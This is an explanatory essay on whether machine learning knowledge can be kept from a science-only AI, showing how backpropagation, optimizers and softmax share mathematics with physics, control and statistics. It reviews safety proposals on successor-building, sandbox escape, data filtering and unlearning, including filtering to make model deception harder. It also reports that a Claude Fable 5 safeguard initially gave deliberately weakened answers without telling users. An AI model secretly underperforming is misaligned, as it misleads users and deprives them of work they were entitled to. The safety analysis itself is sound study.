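# Whether machine learning knowledge can be separated from statistics, optimization and applied mathematics

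## Why a science-only AI might be denied machine learning knowledge

Machine learning is the branch of computing that builds systems which learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Nearly all modern AI comes from it, and AI systems now help build their successors. That worries people who want AI to do science but not to redesign itself. One answer is a science-only AI, a capable system trained on mathematics, natural science and engineering, with other subjects deliberately left out. A stricter version would also leave out machine learning knowledge, meaning what someone needs to know to design, train and improve systems that learn from data. The reasoning is that such a system could find a new battery material but could not build a better version of itself.

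The machine learning knowledge to withhold from a science-only AI is hard to specify because science uses many of the same methods. For example, a system that designs catalysts has to fit reaction rates to noisy measurements using least squares, which chooses the curve with the smallest total squared error. It uses gradients to search for a material that lowers an energy barrier. To judge how far to trust a handful of experiments, it needs Bayesian inference, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. A first course in machine learning teaches all of these methods, so if the system keeps them, it is unclear what has been withheld.

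### How a model learns

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, and those numbers are its parameters. Suppose a chemist thinks that the rate of a reaction is proportional to a concentration c, so that rate = k × c, and measures a rate of 2.1 at concentration 1 and 3.9 at concentration 2. This model has a single parameter, k. A loss function is a number that measures how badly a model fits its data. Here it can be the sum of the squared errors:

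loss = (2.1 − k)² + (3.9 − 2k)²

A first guess of k = 1 gives a loss of 4.82. The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. With one parameter the list has one entry, and at k = 1 that entry is −9.8, so raising k lowers the loss. Training repeats one move, which shifts every parameter a little way against the gradient:

new k = old k − (step size × gradient)

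With a step size of 0.1, k goes from 1 to 1.98 and the loss drops to 0.018. In a problem this small, one well-chosen step reaches the best possible value, but a large network needs many steps.

A language model has billions of parameters. Its loss measures how poorly it predicts the next piece of a text. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, it learns from an enormous amount of text. Shorter stages then turn it into an assistant or a specialist.

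Developers have two ways to keep a subject out of such a model. The first, data filtering, removes text on the subject before pretraining. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to identify harmful material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained models from scratch on the rest. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied filtering to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, because a user cannot switch off a safeguard that consists of missing knowledge. The second, unlearning, alters a trained model so that it no longer shows knowledge of the subject.

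### STEM AI and the problem of successors

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) gives the best-known description of a science-only AI, which it calls STEM AI. Evan Hubinger was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. STEM AI would train only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and its developers would use transparency tools, which inspect the inside of a model, to check that it was not modeling anything outside those problems. Hubinger wanted a system with no model of human beings because a system without one would be much worse at tricking people, a motive that had little to do with machine learning.

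Hubinger pointed out that a model that reasons only about what is inside its sandbox could still create other models that reason about what lies outside. He noted that every scheme for controlling a model's goals has trouble extending its guarantees to further models, and he thought the problem was especially bad in this case. He suggested that developers could either prevent the model from running any internal search for good actions or make sure that such a search ignores the later consequences of its output, but he was unsure which was right.

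Hubinger also worried about what a STEM AI would invent. Its safety would depend on never thinking about people, so it could not help with alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people want. Its technology might therefore make advanced AI much easier to build without making it any more likely to be safe. Hubinger suggested using the system to work on inventions that might assist alignment, such as whole brain emulation, but doubted how much that would help.

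Withholding machine learning knowledge would help reduce the risk of a leak from the sandbox, since a system that cannot design a learning system will struggle to create one that escapes. It would not address the risk from the system's inventions, because a faster chip helps whoever trains the next AI, even if the chip's designer knew nothing about AI. Hubinger did not propose withholding machine learning, and "science, engineering and mathematics" would ordinarily include it.

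The successor problem has since come up in policy discussions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers guarantees that the United States might give about what its AI systems will not do, and points out that a guarantee about one system does not bind the next system it helps to build. One possible fix is for each system to refuse to work on its successor unless the successor will carry the same guarantee. But this chain has to hold over many generations, and developers cannot yet steer even one system reliably. It would also lock in bad principles as well as it would good ones. A cruder solution is to deny a system the knowledge it would need to help build its successor, which makes its promise to refuse unnecessary.

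### Self-improvement and AI design

An older idea is to limit self-improvement directly. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes a class of designs from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. The first really powerful AI would consist of algorithms that people already understand, would get its advantage from something like a very large computing cluster, and would not modify itself extensively. It might solve protein folding or build nanotechnology while people continuously watched its processes. This approach would make several hard problems much simpler, including keeping a system's goals stable while it rewrites itself. It would also give up whatever capability self-improvement would have brought, and nobody knows how much that is.

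Yudkowsky did not think that good intentions would secure the property. He observed that people cannot rewire their own brains, but they wanted to do arithmetic differently from how brains do it, so they made calculators. An AI that thinks very differently from how it would like to think might do something similar with whatever is in its environment. Supervisors would have to catch every attempt, and they might miss some.

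Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that there is no meaningful distinction between self-modification and AI systems doing AI design. Researchers already use powerful computational tools to build AI, the tools will improve, and at some point human involvement will stop helping. He did not see how letting an AI system work on AI changes the nature of the problem if developers can control that system. If it designs new AI systems against their wishes, they have already lost control of it. He allowed that the distinction would matter on an extreme view of how fast AI can take off, in which a project's own AI might create competing systems inside the project that grow too powerful before anyone reacts.

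Yudkowsky replied that this is exactly the kind of scenario to worry about. He expected AI systems to be far better at making AI more capable than at controlling it, and cited Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's early program, which improved itself to some degree but left every question of control to Lenat. Christiano granted that control might be harder to check than capability, since checking it may require a human judge, but he did not accept that AI would help with control "not at all".

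Whichever of them is right about takeoff, Christiano's point affects what to withhold. If redesigning oneself takes the same skill as designing another AI, then locking a system out of its own code protects very little, and one would have to withhold the skill of designing learning systems in general. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* illustrates that a system can lack knowledge of itself without lacking knowledge of machine learning, though in its proposal self-improvement is something to use rather than prevent. The oracle would have no concept of itself, but its operators could still have it improve its own design by describing the system in the third person and asking how scientists might make that type of system better.

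Some cases at the bottom of the scale are also unclear. One commenter on Arbital asked where to put an agent that starts with one set of features for describing its data and gradually replaces them with better ones. The reply to Christiano had already conceded that a network in training can be defined as "improving itself", and had set such cases aside because people still understand the algorithm. An AI that designs catalysts and refits its energy model after every experiment does something similar, and it could hardly do its job without refitting.

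### Proposals to withhold machine learning itself

At least two later proposals name machine learning as something to leave out. In *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023), Beren Millidge proposed dropping machine learning preprints and the main alignment discussion forums from pretraining data to make deception harder. To pass its tests while hiding its goals, a model would need to know that it is in training, how the training works, roughly what its own architecture is, how deployment differs from training, and what its overseers look for. Most of this would be hard to know without those documents.

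Millidge considered the objection that removing the papers might weaken the model's general reasoning, since there is some evidence that training on computer code strengthens it. He doubted that the loss would be large, though he was more confident of this for the forums than for the papers. He granted that a superintelligent system might infer what was missing, but thought filtering easy enough to be worth doing anyway. He guessed that the two sources hold about 80% of the text that would teach a model about itself. His estimate leaves out textbooks and published code, which matter at least as much for preventing a system from building a successor.

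MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025) describes something close to a science-only AI without machine learning knowledge. A weak AI would read medical papers and translate the bare facts into a special-purpose language, and developers would then train a new AI on those facts alone. They would withhold subjects including computer programming, computer science, AI research, human psychology, game theory and decision theory. MIRI considers everything an AI needs to know a "safety burden", but some burdens heavier than others. It argues that an AI that learns programming and reads machine learning papers becomes dangerous sooner than one that learns only medicine.

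MIRI does not expect the idea to work in practice and would rather halt such development altogether. It concedes that a sufficiently powerful intelligence can "figure out machine learning for itself, just like humanity did". The idea therefore offers at most a delay, during which the system might produce cures before the first warning signs appear. MIRI and Millidge both list fields and sources, but neither works out what to do with mathematics that belongs to several fields, such as least squares or the gradient.

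The restriction in commercial use is so far narrower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a language model released in June 2026, describes classifiers that block help with "frontier LLM development", such as building pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training across many machines, or specialised chips. The classifiers act on requests and do not remove knowledge from the model. In the first version, the model gave deliberately weakened answers without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash from researchers within hours, and Anthropic soon made the restriction visible and apologised in a statement reproduced by Simon Willison. Flagged requests now normally go to a less capable model.

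Critics also disputed the line itself. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) calls the border between frontier development and other AI research "extremely blurry, if it exists at all". In a single report from the first days, a reader added that the visible version of the safeguard had switched models during a check of doubtful mathematics in a machine learning preprint. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers the later Fable 5.2, lists this classifier among those with the fewest false alarms as of September 2026. The line may be working because it is narrow. It covers the engineering of very large training runs and leaves nearly all the mathematics unrestricted.

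### Three layers and three tests

Machine learning knowledge has three layers. The bottom layer is mathematical principles, the general tools of calculus, statistics, numerical optimization and linear algebra used throughout science and engineering. The middle layer is named methods that someone invented and wrote up, such as backpropagation (the standard procedure for computing a network's gradient) and the transformer (the network design behind most language models). The top layer is recipe knowledge, facts about what makes large networks train well that people found by experiment and could not derive from theory, such as which step size suits a network of a given size. A system that has to do science needs the general tools, so the open question is whether the methods and recipes can be separated from them.

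A boundary passes the definition test if people or classifiers can consistently say what falls on each side. A chemist might classify a paper about a neural network that predicts the energies of molecules as chemistry, while a computer scientist classifies it as machine learning. If they disagree like this, no one can build a reliable filter, and no inspector can check whether a developer used one.

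Machine learning knowledge passes the removal test if someone can take it out of a model while leaving neighbouring knowledge intact. Researchers describe the task with a forget set, the material a model should lose, and a retain set, the material it should keep. Here the forget set would hold work on training networks, and the retain set would include numerical analysis and statistical physics. Removal also fails if the knowledge is still in the model but no longer appears in its answers. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) checks for this by retraining a model on some of the supposedly removed facts and testing whether it can then answer questions about the others, which would show that those facts were never removed.

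Even a clean removal may not last, because the model might work the knowledge out again from what it still has. The rebuilding test checks whether it can. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes an experiment of this form to find out whether language models can really discover things. The experiment removes a result from a model, along with its lemmas, its paraphrases and anything else that would give it away through a chain of inference, then checks whether the model can re-derive it from permitted axioms and tools. A successful derivation would suggest that the model can make discoveries, but in a science-only AI it would also mean that the boundary had failed.

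A useful boundary has to pass all three tests. A precise definition is no protection if removing the material badly damages the system's ability to do physics, and a clean removal only delays the problem if the system can rebuild what it lost. Passing one test can also mean failing another. For example, the lemmas behind backpropagation include the chain rule of calculus. Without them, the model cannot rebuild the method, but it cannot do mechanics either. Keeping them leaves the materials for rebuilding backpropagation in a system designed to discover things it was never told.

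## The shared mathematics of training a network and fitting a physical model

Almost every neural network learns by backpropagation, which computes a gradient. Physicists and engineers need the same kind of gradient when they fit a simulation to measurements, and they compute it with the adjoint method. A single derivation produces both methods, so backpropagation would be hard to hide from a science-only AI, even though it looks like the obvious method to hide.

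### One derivation for time steps and layers

Take a system that evolves in steps. Its state at step t is xₜ, and a rule f turns each state into the next one with the help of a parameter a:

xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁, a), for t = 1, 2, …, n

The loss depends on the last state, xₙ. Its gradient with respect to a is awkward to compute directly, because a acts at every step and its effect at step 1 changes every later state.

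Lagrange multipliers get around the difficulty. They are an eighteenth-century technique, familiar from mechanics and economics courses, for problems in which some quantities have to obey fixed equations. Each equation gets a multiplier, here pₜ, and everything goes into one expression:

L = loss(xₙ) − Σ pₜ × (xₜ − f(xₜ₋₁, a))

If the states obey the rule, every bracket is zero and L equals the loss, whatever values the multipliers have. The gradient of L is therefore also the gradient of the loss. Since the multipliers are free, one can choose them so that a small shift in any state makes no difference to L. Setting the slope of L with respect to each state to zero gives:

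pₙ = slope of the loss at xₙ

pₜ = pₜ₊₁ × (slope of f with respect to the state, at xₜ)

Now a affects L only where it appears openly in the rule, and the gradient is a plain sum over the steps:

gradient = Σ pₜ × (slope of f with respect to a, at xₜ₋₁)

Each multiplier depends on the one after it, so the calculation runs backwards from the end. When a state consists of many numbers, the slope of f becomes a matrix and the recursion uses its transpose, also called its adjoint.

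The derivation is the same whatever the steps represent. If they are moments in time, it gives the adjoint method, and engineers call the multipliers adjoint variables or costates. If they are the layers of a network, it gives backpropagation. Recht (2016), in *Mates of Costate*, derives both from the same kind of Lagrangian and finds the control engineers' version easier to follow. Yann LeCun had described the correspondence in 1988, and it is now so standard that *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding* (2026) calls it his "classical observation".

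Suppose a biologist starts a culture with 1 million cells, assumes that it grows by the same factor a every hour, and counts 5 million cells after two hours. If xₜ is the modeled number of cells, in millions, after t hours, then x₀ = 1, x₁ = a·x₀ and x₂ = a·x₁. The loss is ½(x₂ − y)², where y = 5 is the final count. The same equations describe a two-layer network in which each layer multiplies its input by the weight a (a network's parameters are usually called weights). The network is trained on one example, with input 1 and correct output 5. Both calculations start from a guess of a = 2.

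| Quantity | Value | In the culture | In the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = a·x₀ | 2 | millions of cells after one hour | output of layer 1 |
| x₂ = a·x₁ | 4 | millions of cells after two hours | output of layer 2 |
| loss = ½(x₂ − y)² | 0.5 | misfit with the count | error on the example |
| p₂ = x₂ − y | −1 | adjoint variable at hour two | error signal at layer 2 |
| p₁ = a·p₂ | −2 | adjoint variable at hour one | error signal at layer 1 |
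| gradient = p₂·x₁ + p₁·x₀ | −4 | slope for the growth factor | slope for the weight |

The gradient is negative, so a should increase. A step of size 0.05 moves it to 2 + 0.05 × 4 = 2.2. The final state becomes 4.84, and the loss drops from 0.5 to 0.0128. This problem is small enough to check the gradient directly. Since x₂ = a², the loss is ½(a² − 5)², and its derivative, 2a(a² − 5), is −4 at a = 2.

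Most networks give each layer its own weight. The two terms of the sum would then be separate gradients, −2 for each layer, and the gradient of a shared weight is their sum. Real layers also pass their output through a nonlinear function, which multiplies each slope by one more factor.

Each multiplier measures how strongly the loss responds to a small change at that step, so adding 10,000 cells at hour one would lower the loss by about 2 × 0.01 = 0.02. *Unifying Physical Backpropagation* (Bösch, Gediz and colleagues, 2026) describes the adjoint variables of a mechanical system in the same way, as the sensitivity of the loss to a force applied at a given moment.

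### What the backward pass saves

Without a backward pass, estimating the gradient would mean nudging each parameter in turn and rerunning the whole system, so a million parameters would take a million and one runs. The adjoint method needs one run forwards and one backwards, however many parameters there are. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, calls this the cheap gradient principle. He quotes the optimization researcher Philip Wolfe, who noticed in 1982 that computing a function together with its gradient usually takes about 1.5 times as much computation as the function alone.

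This saving in computation depends on having a single number to minimize. If a calculation has many outputs and the slopes of all of them are needed, the amount of computation grows with the number of outputs. The backward pass also needs the intermediate states in reverse order, so a program has to store or recompute them. Numerical analysts developed a compromise called checkpointing, which stores some of the states and recomputes the rest. Developers of large language models now use it to fit training into memory.

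Calculating gradients backwards through many steps also multiplies many slopes together. Recht points out that in a linear control problem, early inputs hardly affect the outcome if the system is stable, but the gradient with respect to them can grow exponentially if it is unstable. In a network, a weight of 2 repeated over thirty layers multiplies the error signal by about a billion, and a weight of ½ shrinks it by as much. Network designers call these problems exploding and vanishing gradients. Control theory explains why they happen, but knowing which starting weights avoid them in a large network is mostly recipe knowledge.

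### How several fields found the method

Control engineers had the formulas behind backpropagation by the early 1960s. Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson independently developed gradient methods at about the same time for optimal control, the study of how to steer a system, such as a rocket, while minimizing a quantity such as fuel use. They used these methods largely to compute flight paths. In 1962 Stuart Dreyfus derived their formulas again from the chain rule alone, which is how most machine learning courses now teach backpropagation. Dreyfus (1990) later observed in *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure* that training becomes a standard optimal control problem if one joins all the training examples into a single large network. He added that neural network researchers had rediscovered the Kelley-Bryson formulas for solving it.

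Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, came to the method in 1970 from a different problem. A computer rounds off every intermediate result, and he wanted to know how much each rounding error affects the final answer. *Taylor Expansion of the Accumulated Rounding Error* (Linnainmaa, 1976) has the computer record each operation's two inputs, where the result went, and the rate at which the result changes with each input. Algorithm T in the paper then reads the records from last to first. It starts by giving the final answer a coefficient of 1 and everything else a coefficient of 0. At each record, it multiplies the result's coefficient by the rate for each input and adds the product to that input's coefficient. In the cell culture example, with the loss as the final answer, the coefficients for x₂ and x₁ would be −1 and −2.

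Linnainmaa tested the algorithm on a polynomial of degree 1,000. The run took about 20 times as long as evaluating the polynomial alone, mostly because of bookkeeping, and he thought a lower-level programming language might halve the time. His paper is not about learning. According to Griewank, Linnainmaa did not present the algorithm as an efficient way to compute gradients, and the work drew little response until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s.

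Griewank lists several more discoverers. A chemical engineer named Ostrowski used the method on process models about five years before Linnainmaa, and designers of electronic circuits were using a version of it in the same decade. Bernt Speelpenning discovered it in 1980 while working on compilers, the programs that translate code for a machine. Griewank rediscovered it in 1987, when a colleague challenged him to name a function whose gradient could not be evaluated with about as much computation as the function itself.

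Paul Werbos brought the method to neural networks but saw it as more general. In *Generalization of Backpropagation with Application to a Recurrent Gas Market Model* (1988), he applies a general form he had developed in 1974 to a model of the natural gas market, and traces its roots to numerical analysis and statistics. In a later paper on systems that change over time, he describes backpropagation as a way to get exact derivatives for any large system built from known, differentiable parts, and adds that many of its applications "do not involve neural networks as such".

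*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made the method famous and added a finding about networks. As the procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights, the units between input and output come to represent important features of the task, although nobody specified those features. This finding is much closer to machine learning knowledge in the strict sense, because it cannot be predicted from the chain rule or Lagrange's method.

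The number of discoveries suggests that anyone who knows calculus and needs a gradient through a long calculation will probably find the method. But as Liu points out in *backstory of backpropagation*, the first generation of neural network researchers missed it, even though control theory leads almost inevitably to the algorithm. Frank Rosenblatt, who built the best-known early networks, coined the phrase "back-propagating error-correction procedure", but he meant a set of improvised rules that did not use gradients.

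Liu's first guess is bad luck. Another is that researchers modeled their units on real neurons, which they believed either fire or do not. Such a unit jumps from 0 to 1, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and a backward pass has no gradient to pass back. Liu also suspects that they distrusted gradient descent, expecting it to get stuck in poor solutions, and lacked the computing power to find out that it mostly does not in large networks. If these guesses are right, the researchers had all the calculus they needed but lacked the idea of using smooth units and the experience that would have made the attempt look worthwhile. Alber, Bello and colleagues (2018) showed in *Backprop Evolution* that a program can also search for variants of backpropagation, though they supplied the building blocks.

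### Weather forecasting

A weather forecast has to start from the state of the atmosphere now, and nobody can measure that everywhere. Forecasters estimate it by combining scattered observations with a model of the physics, which they call data assimilation. In the method known as 4D-Var, they look for the starting state from which the model best reproduces all the observations made over a stretch of time. In its simplest form the loss is:

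loss(x₀) = ½ Σ ‖H(xₜ) − yₜ‖²

Here yₜ stands for the observations at time t, and H converts a model state into what the instruments would have recorded. The double bars stand for a weighted sum of squares, in which less accurate instruments count for less. Forecasting centres usually add a term that keeps the starting state close to the previous forecast.

The unknown is now the starting state x₀, and the physics stays fixed. The backward recursion adds a term at each time with observations, and its multiplier at time zero is the gradient. In the cell culture, this would mean treating the growth factor as known and correcting the initial count. *Learning 4DVAR inversion directly from observations* (2022) describes the mechanism as "equivalent to the back-propagation algorithm used to train neural networks".

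Data assimilation was among the earliest uses of the backward pass, according to Griewank. For a long time it was laborious, because someone had to write a second program, the adjoint model, that runs the linearised physics in reverse. Researchers therefore built compilers that generate the adjoint program automatically. *4D-Var using Hessian approximation and backpropagation* (2024) avoids the separate program by writing the forecast model in JAX, a software library popular in machine learning that can compute the gradient itself. The same code handles two conventional numerical models of simplified atmospheric flow and a machine learning model trained to imitate one of them. The method ran much faster than a standard form of 4D-Var written in the same library, but it was not compared with the highly tuned systems that forecasting centres run.

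Some papers on fitting physical models teach network training directly. *Adjoint-Matching Neural Network Surrogates for Fast 4D-Var Data Assimilation* (2021) trains a network to stand in for a slow physical model, so it explains loss functions, backpropagation and training on random samples of the data. A data filter that removed every document explaining backpropagation would also remove this paper's method for estimating the state of the atmosphere.

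### Seismic imaging

Seismologists use the backward pass to map what lies underground. They set off a sound source at the surface, called a shot, and record the echoes at many receivers. In full-waveform inversion, a computer simulates the same shot through a guessed map of wave speeds, compares the simulated recordings with the real ones, and adjusts the map to reduce the sum of squared differences. The map may have thousands or millions of cells, each with its own wave speed, so the gradient must be quick to compute.

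Richardson (2018), in *Seismic Full-Waveform Inversion Using Deep Learning Tools and Techniques*, rewrote this procedure as a neural network. In one dimension, his simulation computes each snapshot of the wave from the two before it:

uₜ = c²Δt²(D²uₜ₋₁ − fₜ₋₁) + 2uₜ₋₁ − uₜ₋₂

In this equation, c is the wave speed, Δt the time between snapshots, D² the second derivative in space, and f the source. A network that applies the same operation repeatedly and passes its state along is a recurrent neural network, a standard type in machine learning. The wave equation fits this description exactly, with each time step as one pass through the layer, the snapshots as the state, and the wave speeds as the weights.

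Richardson then derived the gradient using the rules that deep learning software follows and got the equation seismologists already used. In a numerical test on a random one-dimensional map, the software's automatic calculation gave a gradient similar to those from a hand-written adjoint calculation and from the slow method of changing each cell slightly in turn. Sun and colleagues similarly showed that training such a network on one seismic data set is a case of full-waveform inversion. A later paper, *Numerical analysis of a deep learning formulation of elastic full waveform inversion* (2021), extends their approach to elastic waves, which describe solid rock better than sound waves do.

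Physically, the backward run takes the mismatch at each receiver, feeds it back into the ground as if the receiver were a source, and runs the simulated wave backwards in time. Where this wave overlaps strongly with the forward one, changing the wave speed would change the loss most. Bösch and colleagues study systems in which real waves can perform the backward run. In a linear system where source and detector can trade places without changing the signal, an experimenter can run the device once, run it again with the errors fed in at the output, and get the exact gradient from the two recordings. Nonlinear devices need stricter conditions, including a form of time reversal. Optics and electronics researchers have proposed or built several such schemes. A rule that treated backpropagation as forbidden knowledge would therefore also forbid parts of experimental physics.

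### From the gradient to the next step

A gradient gives only a direction, so an optimizer needs an update rule to turn it into a change in the parameters. The simplest is gradient descent, the rule used on the cell culture. Augustin-Louis Cauchy published it in 1847 as a way to solve systems of equations, with astronomical calculations in mind.

Gradient descent uses all the data for every step, which is wasteful when there are a billion examples. Stochastic gradient descent instead estimates the gradient for each step from a small random sample, called a minibatch. The estimate is noisy, so it is not obvious that the process converges. In 1951 the statisticians Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro analysed the underlying problem of finding the setting at which an average response reaches a target when each measurement contains random error, as when a pharmacologist looks for the dose that works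 on half of all patients. They proved that a search by small corrections converges, under mild conditions, if the step sizes add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. The steps are then large enough in total to reach the answer from any starting point, and they shrink fast enough for the noise to average out. The sequence 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on satisfies both conditions.

Stochastic gradient descent is hard to separate from ordinary laboratory practice. Suppose someone wants the number m that minimizes the average of ½(m − reading)², and the readings arrive one at a time as 3, 5 and 10. The gradient for each reading is m − reading. With step sizes of 1, ½ and ⅓, stochastic gradient descent moves m to 3, then 4, then 6, which is the running average. A definition of machine learning that included every form of stochastic gradient descent would also include the running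 average.

Momentum came from numerical analysis. In 1964 Boris Polyak proposed letting each step carry over part of the one before, like a heavy ball rolling downhill:

velocity = β × old velocity + gradient

new a = old a − step size × velocity

Momentum helps when the loss has the shape of a long, narrow valley. Plain gradient descent bounces between the walls. Momentum largely cancels these sideways movements and builds up movement along the floor. It can also overshoot. With β = 0.9, the second step on the cell culture would take *a* from 2.2 to about 2.42, past the best value of 2.236, and the loss would climb back to about 0.35.

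Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, comes from machine learning itself. It keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m = β₁ × old m + (1 − β₁) × g

v = β₂ × old v + (1 − β₂) × g²

new a = old a − step size × m / (√v + ε)

Both averages start at zero, so Adam first scales them up to correct for this, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The average of the gradient works as momentum. Adam differs from Polyak's method in dividing by √v, which gives each parameter a step suited to the usual size of its own gradient. On the first step, the correction makes m equal to g and √v equal to the size of g, so the parameter moves by almost exactly the step size, whether the gradient is −4 or −4,000. In the cell culture example, the parameter would go from 2 to 2.05. Running averages and division by a typical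 size are routine in signal processing and statistics. The usual values of β₁ and β₂, 0.9 and 0.999, come from trying them on machine learning problems. Some newer optimizers treat a layer's weights as a matrix and borrow more from linear algebra.

Richardson tested Adam on seismic data he generated from a standard synthetic map containing a large body of salt. He compared it with stochastic gradient descent and with L-BFGS-B, an older optimizer that estimates the curvature of the loss from past gradients. After 400 simulated shots, Adam had produced a map close to the true one, while stochastic gradient descent had found only the shallow features. L-BFGS-B had barely moved from its starting map after 1,200 shots. By then it had evaluated only 16 maps, because each evaluation used the whole data set, while Adam had evaluated 201.

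Adam needed tuning first, so Richardson tested twenty combinations of step size and minibatch size on about forty shots each. He says that Adam came out ahead even counting those tests, but warns that this may not hold in general. The best step size was 45.4. Adam's steps are in the units of the parameter, so each early update changed the wave speeds by roughly 45 metres per second, which is reasonable for speeds between about 1,500 and 5,000. A language model needs a step size many thousands of times smaller, and nobody can work out how much smaller from Adam's formula alone.

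### Shared software, and what it leaves out

Researchers in both fields increasingly use the same software. Automatic differentiation libraries such as JAX or TensorFlow, which Richardson used, break a calculation into elementary operations and apply the chain rule backwards through them, much as Linnainmaa's algorithm did. A programmer writes the forward calculation and requests the gradient with the same command, whether the calculation simulates a storm or runs a language model. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook on this software, uses Lagrange multipliers to prove the adjoint method and borrows its vocabulary from optimal control. Someone sorting training data for a science-only AI could reasonably file the book under either field.

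This overlap rules out a version of the proposal that withholds the principle behind backpropagation but keeps weather forecasting, seismic imaging and optimal control. Those fields use the same principle, so removing the word "backpropagation", or every paper on neural networks, would leave the equations in place under another name.

Training a large model takes more than computing gradients, however. Seismologists were computing adjoint gradients long before Richardson's paper, yet he had to adopt three practices from deep learning, which were using minibatches, optimizing with Adam and setting some data aside. He reserved ten of his ninety shots to choose settings and expected colleagues to object, since seismic surveys have little data to spare. The two fields also have different aims. A seismologist wants the parameters themselves, because they form the map of the subsurface, while the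 developer of a language model wants good predictions on new text and has no interest in any single weight.

Knowledge from seismology also fails to carry over to machine learning. Richardson found that TensorFlow stored every snapshot of the wave and would probably run out of memory on a survey of realistic size, because its designers had not expected anyone to backpropagate through thousands of steps. Seismologists had long known how to compress the snapshots, move them to disk or recompute them.

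The largest difference is where the model comes from. In full-waveform inversion, the wave equation fixes what every layer computes, and geologists can usually supply a reasonable first map. In 4D-Var, physics also fixes the model, and the previous forecast provides the starting point. A language model starts with random weights in an architecture that someone had to choose. Bryson's and Kelley's formulas give its gradient exactly, but they don't determine how many layers to use, how to set the initial weights, how to change the step size during training, or how much text a model of a given size needs.

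## Probability and linear algebra shared by physics, statistics and language models

Computing a gradient requires a loss and a model that produces it. A language model needs a loss suited to text, a way to turn its scores into probabilities, and an operation that combines information from each word with information from the words around it. Statisticians and physicists had a formula for each of these long before anyone trained a language model. Machine learning added very little to some and a good deal to others. A science-only AI would have to work out any withheld additions itself.

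### Maximum likelihood and the cross-entropy loss

Maximum likelihood, which the statistician Ronald Fisher set out in 1922, is a rule for fitting models: choose the parameters that make the observed data most probable. The probability of a whole data set is a product of many small numbers, which is awkward to work with. Statisticians therefore take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and reverse the sign to get something to minimize:

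loss = −Σ log p(what happened)

In machine learning this is the cross-entropy loss, usually averaged over the data. Language models are pretrained to minimize it. The outcome they predict is the next token in a text, which may be a whole word or only part of one. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 to the three words that actually come next. The probability of the sequence is 0.0125, and the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 + 2.30 = 4.38, or 1.46 per word.

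Least squares follows from the same rule. If measurement errors have a bell-shaped distribution, the log-probability of a reading falls with the square of its error, so least squares picks the most likely curve. A chemist fitting a rate constant this way applies the same principle as a developer training a language model.

Logistic regression applies it to yes-or-no outcomes. Biologists took it up in the 1940s to estimate how the chance that an insect dies depends on the dose of a poison:

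score = w × dose + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 gives 0.88. This model is also a neural network with one layer and one unit, which multiplies its input by a weight, adds a constant and passes the result through a smooth curve. The slope of the loss with respect to the score is p − y, where y is 1 if the insect died and 0 if it did not. The error signal in the cell culture example had the same form.

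Machine learning added further layers, in which the outputs of many such units become the inputs of others. A statistician could easily write down the resulting formula but would have good reasons not to use it. Swapping two units in a middle layer, along with their connections, leaves every prediction unchanged, so the data cannot determine the weights uniquely. A model with more parameters than observations also ought to fit the noise. Yet large networks often predict well, which classical statistics gave little reason to expect.

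### The Boltzmann distribution and softmax

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so it needs a version of the logistic curve for many outcomes. The network produces a score for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = e^(score(i)/T) / Σ e^(score(j)/T)

Ludwig Boltzmann used this formula in 1868 to describe gases. In his version the score is minus the energy of a state, and T is the temperature, here in units that make the physical constant equal to 1. Three states with energies 0, 1 and 2 have these probabilities:

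| Energy | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| 1 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.186 |

At temperature 1, for example, the three exponentials are 1, 0.368 and 0.135, and dividing each by their sum, 1.503, gives the middle column. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The "temperature" setting in many language models is this same T. At a low setting, the model nearly always picks the most likely word, and its choices vary more as the setting rises.

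Salazar (2021) states in *Nonequilibrium thermodynamics of self-supervised learning* that the softmax layer is a Gibbs distribution, also called a Boltzmann distribution. With only two states, the formula reduces to the logistic curve, and the score is the energy gap divided by the temperature. The poison's dose curve and the state probabilities of a two-level atom therefore follow the same function.

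John Bridle named softmax in 1989. He wanted a network's outputs to be positive and add up to one, and he described his solution as a generalization of the logistic curve. Anyone who knew either that curve or Boltzmann's formula could have taken the same step. Softmax differs from Boltzmann's formula only in that it assigns an energy to something that has none, and the user chooses the temperature instead of measuring it. Chemists need Boltzmann's formula to calculate what share of a substance's molecules has each possible shape, so a science-only AI would have to keep it.

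### From magnets to memories

The sum in Boltzmann's formula runs over every possible state. That is manageable for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens but not for a magnet. In the Ising model of magnetism, published in 1925, each atom has a spin s that is either +1 or −1, and the energy is a sum over pairs of atoms:

E = −Σ J(ij) × s(i) × s(j)

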